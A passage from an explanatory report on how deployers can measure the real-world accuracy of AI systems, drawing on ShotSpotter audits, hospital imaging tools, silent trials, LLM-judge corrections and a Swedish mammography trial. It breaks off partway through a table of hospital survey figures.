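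The managers then examined their own labels and found them no more reliable. Looking at one outline of a brain tumour, they said they would each have drawn it very differently. The field has several standards for the task, which give different results. For bone age, one manager admitted having no idea how consistent the hospital's experts were with each other, or even with themselves.

The department took three of the five tools forward. It chose the brain tumour tool because one manager called the department's existing way of measuring tumours "horrible", and the bone age tool because it might improve a task without a settled standard. It chose the chest X-ray tool because a radiologist would still read every image, so wrongly prioritising a case would do little harm as long as the tool did not miss urgent ones. The department left the future of the two breast tools open. Both the mammogram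 tool and the radiologists had made many errors in the pilot, and the ultrasound tool seemed to slow radiologists down because they had to draw boxes around each lump. According to the 2023 article, the managers decided to design a new breast cancer tool with in-house data scientists, using better labels.

None of these decisions rested on a firm accuracy figure. The managers pursued two tools for tasks in which nobody could say what the right answer was, and hesitated over the two whose outputs could have been checked against a biopsy. They weighed the harm a wrong output could do against how badly they needed help. That may be a sensible way to choose a tool, but it leaves the hospital without a baseline for detecting whether the tool later gets worse.

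### Missing, altered and late answers

Even when cases have clear right answers, the deployer may learn those answers for only some cases, or too late. The most common reason is that staff check only the cases the system flags. The tax office described earlier has a system that flags 1,140 of 10,000 returns, and investigators find 160 frauds among them. If the other 8,860 returns contain 40 frauds, the system has caught 80% of all fraud. If they contain 400, it has caught 29%. The office's files would look the same either way, so it would have to check some of the unflagged returns to tell the difference.

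A second source of information can reveal what a system missed. In 2023 Durham, North Carolina, piloted ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts the police. An audit led by Duke University economist Philip Cook found that 40% of the 282 confirmed gunshots in the pilot area, or about 113, had reached the police only through 911 calls, according to Smart Cities Dive. The count still leaves out any shots that neither the sensors nor a caller reported. In Chicago, the police emailed the company behind ShotSpotter at least 575 times in 2023 about shootings the system had missed or put in the wrong place, according to Type Investigations (2024). It had earlier missed a 55-round shooting that wounded two men, when nearby sensors were not working properly.

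Acting on a prediction can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. Suppose a hospital's system flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 50 of them would do so without extra care. Nurses prevent 30 of those cases, so the records show that only 20 of the flagged patients deteriorated. The alerts appear to be right 20% of the time, but they would have appeared right 50% of the time if the nurses had ignored them. With the sepsis alerts described earlier, acting on an alert could instead raise measured accuracy. In hiring, an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have worked, so there is no outcome to compare with the prediction.

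Outcomes can also take months to arrive, and errors often take longer to appear than successes. Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms and 10 of them have cancer. The system flags eight of the ten, and biopsies confirm these within weeks. The other two women are diagnosed later in the year, when they develop symptoms. After three months the system seems to have caught eight cancers out of eight, and after a year eight out of ten. One Urbanside manager raised this concern about the breast pilots, which used three-month follow-up for some patients, and said that it takes at least a year to recognise a missed cancer. If the vendor replaces the model after six months, the corrected figure applies to a version that the hospital no longer uses.

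### Is an unconfirmed gunshot alert an error?

ShotSpotter has all of these problems, and the dispute over its accuracy in New York is mostly about ground truth. Sensors pick up a loud noise, software classifies it, and an employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, reviews the recording, usually in under a minute. If the reviewer thinks it was gunfire, the police get an alert with a location. By June 2023 the New York City Police Department (NYPD) had paid $45.4 million for the service.

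The contract has its own definition of good performance, which the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) sets out:

performance = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings dismissed as other noise).

The target is 90%. The formula resembles sensitivity, but it counts every alert as a real shooting, whether or not the police find anything. A missed shooting counts only if the police learn of it in some other way and confirm it. In Manhattan in February 2022 there were 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and 5 dismissed ones, so the score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. Another 165 false alerts that month would have raised the score to 270 ÷ 300 and met the target. The highest confirmation rate the auditors found in any month they sampled across the city was a fifth of alerts. At that rate, Manhattan would have had 21 confirmed detections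 and 30 failures, a sensitivity of about 41%.

The auditors therefore looked at what officers found when they arrived. They used the police log of alerts for eight months in 2022 and 2023, including the month with the lowest performance rate. The log counts an alert as confirmed if there is physical evidence, video, a victim, an eyewitness, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting. Police confirmed 20% and 17% of alerts in the two months from 2022, and between 8% and 13% a month in the first half of 2023. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts, of which they confirmed 122, found 47 to be unfounded (firecrackers, for example) and could not settle the remaining 771.

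The same 940 alerts support very different accuracy figures, depending on what happens to those 771.

| Treatment of the 771 unsettled alerts | Alerts that are right | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 122 of 940 = 13% | Real gunfire always leaves evidence that officers find |
| Leave them out | 122 of 169 = 72% | The unsettled alerts resemble the settled ones |
| Count them as right | 893 of 940 = 95% | Officers always recognise a false alarm |

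The NYPD rejected the first treatment. It told the auditors that the log records only what officers establish at the scene, and that later evidence can confirm an alert that was initially unconfirmed. The auditors answered that the NYPD does not record later confirmations and should start doing so instead of giving up on the measure. When the auditors asked for a better standard, the NYPD said it was open to suggestions but had not received any.

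SoundThinking raised a similar objection. In *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report’s Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024) argue that people who fire guns leave quickly and sometimes pick up the shell casings, so an empty street doesn't prove that no one fired. Clark is the company's chief executive, and the other two sit on its board. They add that the audit "measures the wrong thing" because fast help for victims is what matters, and they cite an outside review that put the system's accuracy above 97% across all customers. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* describes such a review and calls it baseless to treat a missing police report as a measure of accuracy.

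The vendor is right that missing evidence doesn't prove a false alarm. It doesn't prove gunfire either, and a figure near 97% cannot come out of New York's June records unless nearly all the unsettled alerts count as correct. The Comptroller, Brad Lander, made the opposite mistake. In the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), he said that the system sends officers to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". His own auditors had found that the police ruled out gunfire in only 5% of the June alerts. (Lander returned the contract because of procedural flaws, and said the audit played no part in that decision.)

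So an alert without evidence should count as unknown when the question is how well the detector recognises gunfire. On these records the answer lies between 13% and 95%, which is too wide to support either side. The 13% is still useful to a police chief planning patrols, because it is the share of trips on which officers found evidence of a shooting. Officers spent about 427 hours that month on the other 818 alerts. But that share depends on how officers search as well as on the sensors. SoundThinking's Tom Chittum told Smart Cities Dive that police find more evidence when they return in daylight after a night-time alert. Lander has suggested cutting the vendor's fee if more than half of the alerts are unconfirmed. Under such a clause the vendor could lose money because officers searched badly, and it could protect its fee by sending fewer alerts and missing more shootings.

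Fayetteville, North Carolina, commissioned its own evaluation of ShotSpotter, and the results varied with the police record used to check the alerts. Gettleman and Kendall (2025), in *Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*, compared alerts that had no matching 911 call with three sets of police data. They found that 1.5% matched a case in the city's public file of crimes against persons, 17.8% had an incident number, and 23.7% had some evidence or a report in the police's ShotSpotter workbook. The first figure is low partly because a shot that hits nobody may never be recorded as a crime against a person. Gettleman and Kendall concluded that they could not assess the accuracy of the alerts, because the data do not separate false alarms from real gunfire that left no trace.

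Cities continue to buy gunshot detection without this information. Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract despite little data showing that the technology is effective, according to Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*.

### Measuring accuracy when experts disagree

One of the Urbanside managers said of the radiologists' readings, "There's no gold standard." When two qualified people reach different conclusions from the same scan, accuracy may seem impossible to measure, since any figure would show only whose opinion the evaluator preferred. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at between 10% and 20% of cases, and they note that experts also disagree in criminal justice, college admissions and investment.

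But experts rarely disagree about everything, and an evaluator can report how much the disagreement matters. Suppose three radiologists label 100 scans. They agree on 80 and split on the other 20, and the system matches them on 76 of the 80. Its accuracy is 95% on the undisputed scans and between 76% and 96% on all 100, depending on how many of the disputed scans it labeled correctly. A hospital might use the system for routine cases and have two radiologists read the kinds of scan they tend to disagree on. A buyer who sees a range as wide as New York's learns that nobody has the data to back a precise claim. The range does not account for errors that all the experts share, such as errors they might make if nobody had shown them the earlier images.

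A second approach is to measure how often experts agree with one another and use that rate as the benchmark. If two radiologists give the same answer on 85% of scans, a system that agrees with each of them on 84% is about as close to them as they are to each other. Without the 85% figure for comparison, 84% would look like a poor result. The comparison is fair only if the experts work as they normally do, which they did not in the mammogram study. This approach also measures conformity, so a system that is right where most experts are wrong will score badly.

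The same idea helps with gunshots, since police also rely on residents' calls, which are often impossible to confirm. In Fayetteville, 18.0% of 911 calls about gunfire led to an incident number, almost the same as the 17.8% for ShotSpotter alerts without a call. If a missing incident number proved that the sensors were wrong, it would also prove that more than four in five callers were wrong. Durham's figures are less favorable to the technology, implying that police confirmed about 9% of the notifications that came only from ShotSpotter and about 28% of those that came only from 911. The two comparisons don't contradict each other, because the cities defined confirmation differently, but each is more informative than ShotSpotter's rate alone.

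Where outcomes exist, they are the best way to settle a disagreement. A biopsy can show which of two radiologists was right about a lump, though with the cost and delay described above. No such test can show exactly where the edge of a brain tumour lies on a scan, but a deployer can still check whether using the system improves something it cares about, such as how soon urgent patients are seen. Bratton and colleagues want ShotSpotter judged this way, and the New York auditors did measure response times. In June 2023 officers reached the scene of an alert in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 calls about outdoor shots. The gain of 1 minute 38 seconds was much smaller than the five minutes that public data had suggested, though the NYPD points out that the comparison leaves out the time people take to decide to call. A faster response helps a victim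 only if there was a shooting, so a city that measures response times still needs to know how many of its alerts are false.

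## How to measure accuracy where the system is used

Once a deployer has chosen its ground truth, it can start measuring accuracy. It first states the decision that the accuracy figure has to support, describes the context, and sets a baseline and a tolerable error rate. It then sets up logs, runs a silent trial, labels a random sample of live cases, and repeats the sampling on a schedule, with a rule for when to stop using the system. Labelling is usually the expensive part, and a deployer that skips the early steps may label the wrong cases.

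### Start from the decision

Which figure to measure depends on the decision. To learn whether its fraud system beats the inspectors' old way of choosing returns, the tax office from the earlier examples needs the share of investigations that find fraud under each method. To learn whether inspectors can ignore the returns that the system does not flag, it needs the share of those returns that are fraudulent.

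Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that evaluators often start with data collected for another purpose and read a comparison into them. Their main example is self-driving cars. California required companies testing these cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, when automated driving stopped and a human took over. A company that tests on quiet roads may report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a city centre, even if its software is worse. Federal regulators also collect crash reports, but several reports can describe the same crash, and they lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

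A count of failures is hard to interpret without a record of exposure, the number of opportunities the system had to fail. Suppose one benefits office knows of 40 wrong letters written by its AI system, and another knows of 15. If the first office sent 20,000 letters and the second sent 1,000, their known error rates are 0.2% and 1.5%, so the second office's system appears less accurate despite having fewer known errors. These rates include only the errors that somebody noticed and reported, so an office that makes complaining easy may look worse than one that doesn't, even if their systems are equally accurate.

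Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what an evaluator assumes when using operational data to compare systems. It specifies the capability being measured, the exposure, the conditions under which the claim holds, how events get into the data, and who controls the data and the choice of comparison. They consider a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver stronger evidence than raw crash counts, because it measured crashes relative to exposure, in this case miles driven. The study's conclusion still depends on whether the human drivers in the comparison faced similar roads and conditions. Lin and colleagues have not applied the contract to a real evaluation, and they leave open how well it would work outside driving.

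### Describe the context

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to decide what to measure. An evaluation team interviews the people who will use the system, be accountable for it or be affected by its results, and reads the organisation's policies and process maps. It then restates their concerns as things that can be observed. The resulting "Context Brief" records who is involved, where decisions are made, how the system might affect them, and what nobody yet knows.

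The example is an invented rail operator that uses AI to rank applicants for jobs as rail operations controllers. Its recruiters also question a chatbot about the candidates. The operator's staff want to know whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether they rely on it too much. The team records these questions under "productivity" and "over-reliance". According to the brief, recruiters are short of time and have begun to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. The ranking may not account for skill in managing disruptions, and nobody knows how often recruiters override it or whether anyone records the overrides.

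The brief separates questions that a team can answer on a computer from those that require observing people at work. The operator could check on a computer whether the system gives the same CV the same rank twice, but would have to watch recruiters, or at least log which applications they open and in what order, to learn whether they read the lower-ranked ones.

The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that a Context Brief leads to better measurements. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills and up-to-date documents that the process requires. The brief also doesn't specify the final metrics, so the deployer still has to decide how many errors it can accept.

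### Fix the baseline and the tolerable error

Organisations should write target accuracy rates and error tolerances into the test plan, according to the ICO's *Statistical accuracy*. If managers set the target after seeing the results, they may be tempted to set it at whatever accuracy the system achieved.

The target also needs a baseline, normally the accuracy of the procedure that the system would replace or assist. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on past images of 115,973 women from five UK screening services. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, while the first human reader found 43.7%. Both figures are low because the team counted every cancer that came to light within 39 months, including those that the original screening missed. Of the cancers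 that screening had detected, the system found 91.3%. This figure is not comparable with the reader's 43.7% because the two use different ground truths.

Before the study, the team decided that the system's sensitivity and specificity could each be up to five percentage points below the first reader's. The system easily met the limit for specificity, with 94.3% against the reader's 95.2%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 4.8% to 5.7% of women without cancer, an increase of almost a fifth. A system that used the full five-point margin would have doubled the number of false alarms and still passed. A deployer can avoid this by stating the tolerance as a number of people or hours, such as how many extra women its clinics could examine each week.

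### Log what the system does and how often

Lin and colleagues warn that information about exposure and failures may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. For each case, a useful log holds:

- the input as the system received it, and the time
- the output, including any score and the threshold then in force
- the version of the model, and the instructions and settings
- what the user saw and did, including overrides
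- the true answer, when it becomes known

The log should include the cases that the system could not handle. Google's system excluded women with breast implants and images with missing views, so its accuracy figures do not cover them. The log will also miss any use that the deployer doesn't know about. Participants in the US government workshops that Rao and colleagues summarise complained that staff use AI tools through personal accounts and devices. Participants also worried that logs could expose private information, so a deployer has to limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

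The ICO advises organisations to keep earlier versions of a model so they can go back to one if accuracy drifts. A customer of a cloud service may not have this option unless its contract provides for it.

### Run a silent trial

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while the staff who make the decisions cannot see its outputs. It is also called a "shadow trial" or "silent evaluation" (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*), and the ICO calls it "ghost mode". The trial tests the system with the deployer's own equipment, data and threshold, without affecting anyone. Since nobody acts on the outputs, they cannot change the outcomes that the evaluator later uses to score them.

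A team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran such a trial in 2020. Its model used ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys to predict which of them would need surgery for a blockage. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the AUC was 0.90 in the development test but 0.50, no better than chance, on 523 kidneys in the silent trial. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney as blocked.

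The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and the proportion of left to right kidneys had also changed. Adjusting the model for age and side hardly helped. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model raised the AUC to 0.85.

The team had found this remedy using the same 523 kidneys, so it needed new cases to test whether the remedy worked. It retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUC was 0.91. Sensitivity was 97% but specificity was 54%, so the model would still have raised a false alarm for almost half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery.

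The file-format problem would have been hard to find from the developer's test report, because the model worked as reported on the images it was built for. A silent trial can also reveal a bad threshold in a system that otherwise works well. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 screening sites in London in the winter of 2023–24, using thresholds they had set on data from about 2016. After two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service, where the first human readers recalled 3.8%. At the other service, the system would have recalled 12.3% and the first readers recalled 5.3%.

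The system ranked the images as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores. Kelly and colleagues attribute the change to newer scanners, a different mix of cases and human readers who had become more selective. They adjusted the threshold, aiming to bring the system's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The system met this target at one service (6.7% against the reader's 4.7%) but not at the other (10% against 4.7%).

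The researchers used recall rates because the cancer outcomes were not yet available. A recall rate can show that a system flags too many women, but not whether it flags the women who have cancer. The whole trial included only 73 cancers detected by screening, too few to tell whether accuracy differed between groups of women.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how another UK team ran a chest X-ray system in the same way and used the results to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that healthcare has no standard method for silent trials. Two hospitals that both report one may therefore have done quite different things. A silent trial also doesn't measure how staff respond to the outputs. The deployer can learn that only after some staff see them.

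### Label a random sample of live cases

After the system goes live, the deployer can draw cases from the log at random and have reviewers determine the right answers. Complaints and staff error reports help find faults, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many errors went unreported. Where the task allows it, reviewers should decide the right answer before they see the system's output, so that it doesn't sway them.

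The number of cases depends on the expected error rate *p* and the margin *d* that the deployer can accept on either side. At 95% confidence,

number of cases = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

For an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, the required sample size is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,825 cases.

| Expected error rate | Margin | Labelled cases needed |
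|---|---|---|
| 5% | ± 3 points | 203 |
| 5% | ± 2 points | 457 |
| 5% | ± 1 point | 1,825 |
| 20% | ± 5 points | 246 |
| 20% | ± 2 points | 1,537 |
| 1% | ± 0.5 points | 1,522 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of labels needed. The total number of cases matters much less. For the one-point margin, an organisation with 10 million cases needs 1,825 labels, and one with 10,000 cases needs about 1,540.

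A system may still make errors even if a random sample of its cases contains none. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A deployer that finds none in 300 can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. When a sample has no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about three divided by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

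Sensitivity is harder to measure than overall accuracy because only real cases count towards it. The tax office needs 246 fraudulent returns to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points. If 2% of returns are fraudulent, it would have to examine about 12,300 random returns, more than the 10,000 it receives in a year. Kelly and colleagues estimate that they would need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to show whether their system is as accurate as human readers for one subgroup of women. Their data included 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity.

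### Sample rare and risky cases more heavily

A deployer can label more cases from the groups it worries about if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a hospital's AI system writes 10,000 discharge summaries a year, 1,000 of them for patients who take many medicines. Reviewers check 500 summaries from this group and 500 from all the others. They find serious errors in 50 summaries from the first group (10%) and 10 from the second (2%).

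Adding these up gives 60 errors in 1,000 summaries, or 6%, but this is too high because half the sample came from a group that makes up only a tenth of the patients. The hospital has to weight each rate by the group's share of all summaries:

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

A simple random sample of 1,000 would have contained only about 100 patients on many medicines, and the margin for their error rate would have been about 5.9 points. Including 500 of them reduces that margin to 2.6 points but increases the margin for the overall estimate from 1.0 to 1.1 points.

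The same method helps to estimate how many cases the system missed. Suppose the tax office, which found 160 frauds among its flagged returns, also checks a random tenth of the 8,860 unflagged ones and finds four more. These four stand for about 40 frauds, so the system caught about 160 out of 200, a sensitivity of 80%. Without that weighting, the office would calculate 160 out of 164, or 98%. Because the sample contained only four frauds, the unflagged returns could plausibly contain anywhere from 11 to 102, and the sensitivity could be anywhere from 61% to 94%. That range is still much better than no estimate, and checking more unflagged returns would narrow it.

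The ICO suggests giving human reviewers the uncertain or ambiguous cases first. This finds errors efficiently, but the error rate among these cases will usually be higher than among all cases. To get an unbiased estimate, the deployer needs to give every case a known chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a method for choosing which cases to label on a fixed budget and applies it to evaluating healthcare AI.

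### Correct the count of an automated judge

Many deployers cannot afford thousands of human labels, so they have another AI model judge the outputs. The judge misses some errors and flags some correct outputs, so if it flags 8% of outputs, the true error rate could be higher or lower than 8%. The deployer can estimate the true rate if it knows the judge's sensitivity (the share of wrong outputs the judge flags) and specificity (the share of correct outputs it does not flag).

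*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction. The flagged outputs consist of real errors that the judge caught and correct outputs that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate).

Solving this for the error rate gives

true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

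If the judge flags 8% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, the estimated error rate is (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.76, or 5.3%. Out of 10,000 outputs, about 526 would be wrong, and the judge would flag 421 of them. It would also flag 379 of the 9,474 correct ones, for a total of 800 flags. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

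The deployer has to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a calibration set. If this set is small, the corrected error rate can be very uncertain. For example, if the specificity of 96% comes from 500 correct outputs, its margin is about 1.7 points, and this alone means that the true error rate behind the 5.3% estimate could be anywhere between about 3% and 7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the calibration cases that makes this interval shorter.

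*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this method. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The study used these two figures to correct the judge's counts on up to 65,704 pairs. It repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly varied inputs, so that the confidence intervals included the uncertainty from the small calibration set. The correction assumes that the judge was equally accurate across all the pairs.

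This assumption can fail when a workplace switches models. If a judge tends to overlook omissions, its sensitivity will fall when the new model invents less and omits more. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a deployer can reuse a calibration set for another model only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on that model's outputs. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, which means the judge is barely better than guessing. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 55%, a change of one point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by almost seven points.

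### Combine many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a judge without estimating its sensitivity and specificity separately. People label a random sample of the system's outputs, while the judge labels that sample and a much larger set of other outputs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula that can be rearranged as

estimate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the sample).

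λ (lambda) sets how much weight the estimate gives the judge. Suppose reviewers find errors in 6% of 1,000 random summaries, while the judge flags 9% of the same summaries and 8% of another 19,000. The sample apparently contains a few more bad summaries than usual, so the 6% is probably slightly too high. With λ set to 0.5, the estimate is 6% + 0.5 × (8% − 9%) = 5.5%.

A judge that consistently flags too much doesn't bias this estimate, because the same excess appears in both of its rates and cancels out. But the reviewers' sample has to be drawn at random from the same system and period as the larger set, so a calibration set from an earlier model isn't suitable.

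The savings depend on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. With the judge from the previous example, which had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, the 1,000 human labels would be about as informative as 1,600 labels without a judge. The margin would shrink from about 1.4 points to 1.1. Giving the judge full weight (λ = 1) would make the estimate slightly less precise than using the human labels alone. Even a fairly good judge therefore reduces human labelling by well under half when errors are rare. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for choosing the number of human labels. If the judge's labels carry no information, these formulas give the same number as the classical formulas.

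### Repeat the measurement, and know when to stop

Labelling takes time, so many deployers also watch for drift using data they already have. A drift detector compares recent inputs or scores with those from a reference period. It might track the average age of patients, the share of records without a blood test and the share of cases flagged, and raise an alarm when one changes by more than chance would explain. It doesn't need labels, so it can run every day.

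But a change in inputs doesn't always change accuracy. If the tax office starts receiving more returns from self-employed people, the detector will raise an alarm even if the system handles these returns as well as any others. Accuracy can also change while the inputs stay the same. If a new law makes a common deduction illegal, the returns may look the same as the year before, but the system will miss a new kind of fraud. In Toronto, a detector would have flagged that the children were younger, but this explained very little of the failure. In London, the patients varied so much from week to week that Kelly and colleagues struggled to detect drift at all.

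A drift alarm is a reason to label some cases, but the lack of an alarm is not evidence that accuracy has held up. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, states that accuracy can't be measured without labelled data. Some methods claim to detect a loss of accuracy without labels, but *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that their guarantees depend on assumptions about the model's calibration, which drift can invalidate. These methods also tend to need many cases. The paper proposes using prediction-powered inference to monitor a system with a small number of true labels.

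Nobody has established how often to repeat the measurement. Rao and colleagues list the best frequency as an open question, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, finds that practical standards for how often to check a system and what thresholds should trigger action remain incomplete. A reasonable schedule depends on how many cases the system handles and how much harm an error does, and includes an extra check whenever the vendor changes the model. The ICO also suggests running the AI system alongside a traditional decision process and investigating any significant differences.

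A rule for pausing the system has to allow for chance. Suppose the hospital tolerates serious errors in 5% of its summaries and reviews 200 random ones a month. If the error rate is exactly 5%, it will find an average of 10 summaries with serious errors a month. If it pauses the system whenever it finds 17 or more, it will pause unnecessarily in about 2.4% of months, or a 25% chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a year. If the error rate doubles to 10%, it will pause the system in about four months out of five. The hospital could reduce unnecessary pauses by immediately checking another 200 summaries. For an error that could kill a patient, it might pause the system after a single confirmed case. It also needs to decide beforehand who can order the pause and how staff will write summaries in the meantime.

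### Testing the whole procedure in breast screening

The measurements so far mostly concern the system's outputs, but a randomised trial can measure the accuracy of a system together with the people who use it, by comparing their results with those of the existing procedure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of such a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

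In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the system marking suspicious areas for them. This reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

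The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. These are often more aggressive, and some were already visible on the earlier mammogram. The researchers followed the women for two years. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

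| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the analysis, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported screening as "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that criterion. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is unlikely to be much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. ecancer's report nonetheless states that AI reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12%. If the observed rates were the true ones, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each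 group to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

The evidence that screening with AI finds more cancers is much stronger. In a review of the trial's publications, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the detection rate was 29% higher, with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%. The rise in sensitivity was also statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation because sensitivity in this trial is the share of all known cancers that screening found. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. Without that reduction, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 out of 431, or 78%.

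Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from finding additional cancers at screening. Some of these would probably have appeared more than two years later, and finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused any harm, in which case the women went through unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

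The results apply to the whole procedure, including the triage rule and the radiologists, who were moderately to highly experienced. The trial didn't measure how accurate the AI system would be alone or with less experienced readers. It also used only one type of mammography machine and one AI system, in one country. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, recommends continuous monitoring wherever health services introduce such tools. Few AI products have faced a comparable test. Researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

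## How many organisations measure it

Few AI products have gone through a randomised trial, so deployers that want to know how accurate their systems are usually have to test them themselves. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report that they have tested its accuracy. But for more than a third of the AI systems they were using, Dutch public organisations did not know whether the system met expectations, and the US tax agency had testing records for only one of the five systems that an inspector examined. Nearly all of this evidence is what organisations told surveyors or auditors about their tests, and it includes very few results.

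### One hospital survey, several headline figures

With funding from the US health department, the American Hospital Association sends a yearly questionnaire on information technology (IT) to the chief executive of every US hospital. The person who knows most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer, fills it in. One question concerns predictive AI, meaning models that estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or of missing an appointment. Hospitals state what share of these models has been "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system" for accuracy. They can answer all, most, some, few, none or "don't know".

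ONC, the health department's technology office, analysed the answers in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025). Its figures cover hospitals whose predictive AI works inside the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' files. In 2024, 71% of these hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and another 11% had tested some or few. ONC combines the two groups and reports that 82% evaluated accuracy. Another 15% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that had tested no models. The combined figure for evaluating or monitoring models after they went into use was 79%, and 18% did not know.

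In 2024, about 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their health records. That 71% includes about 50% of all hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, 8% that had tested some or few, 2% that had tested none, and 11% that did not know.

Paige Nong and colleagues' study of the 2023 survey, published in *Health Affairs*, gives a lower figure. It found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives another figure, based on the 2024 answers. The figures differ mostly because the researchers grouped the same answers in different ways.

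| Hospitals that evaluated accuracy | Survey year | Hospitals included | What a hospital had to report to count | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
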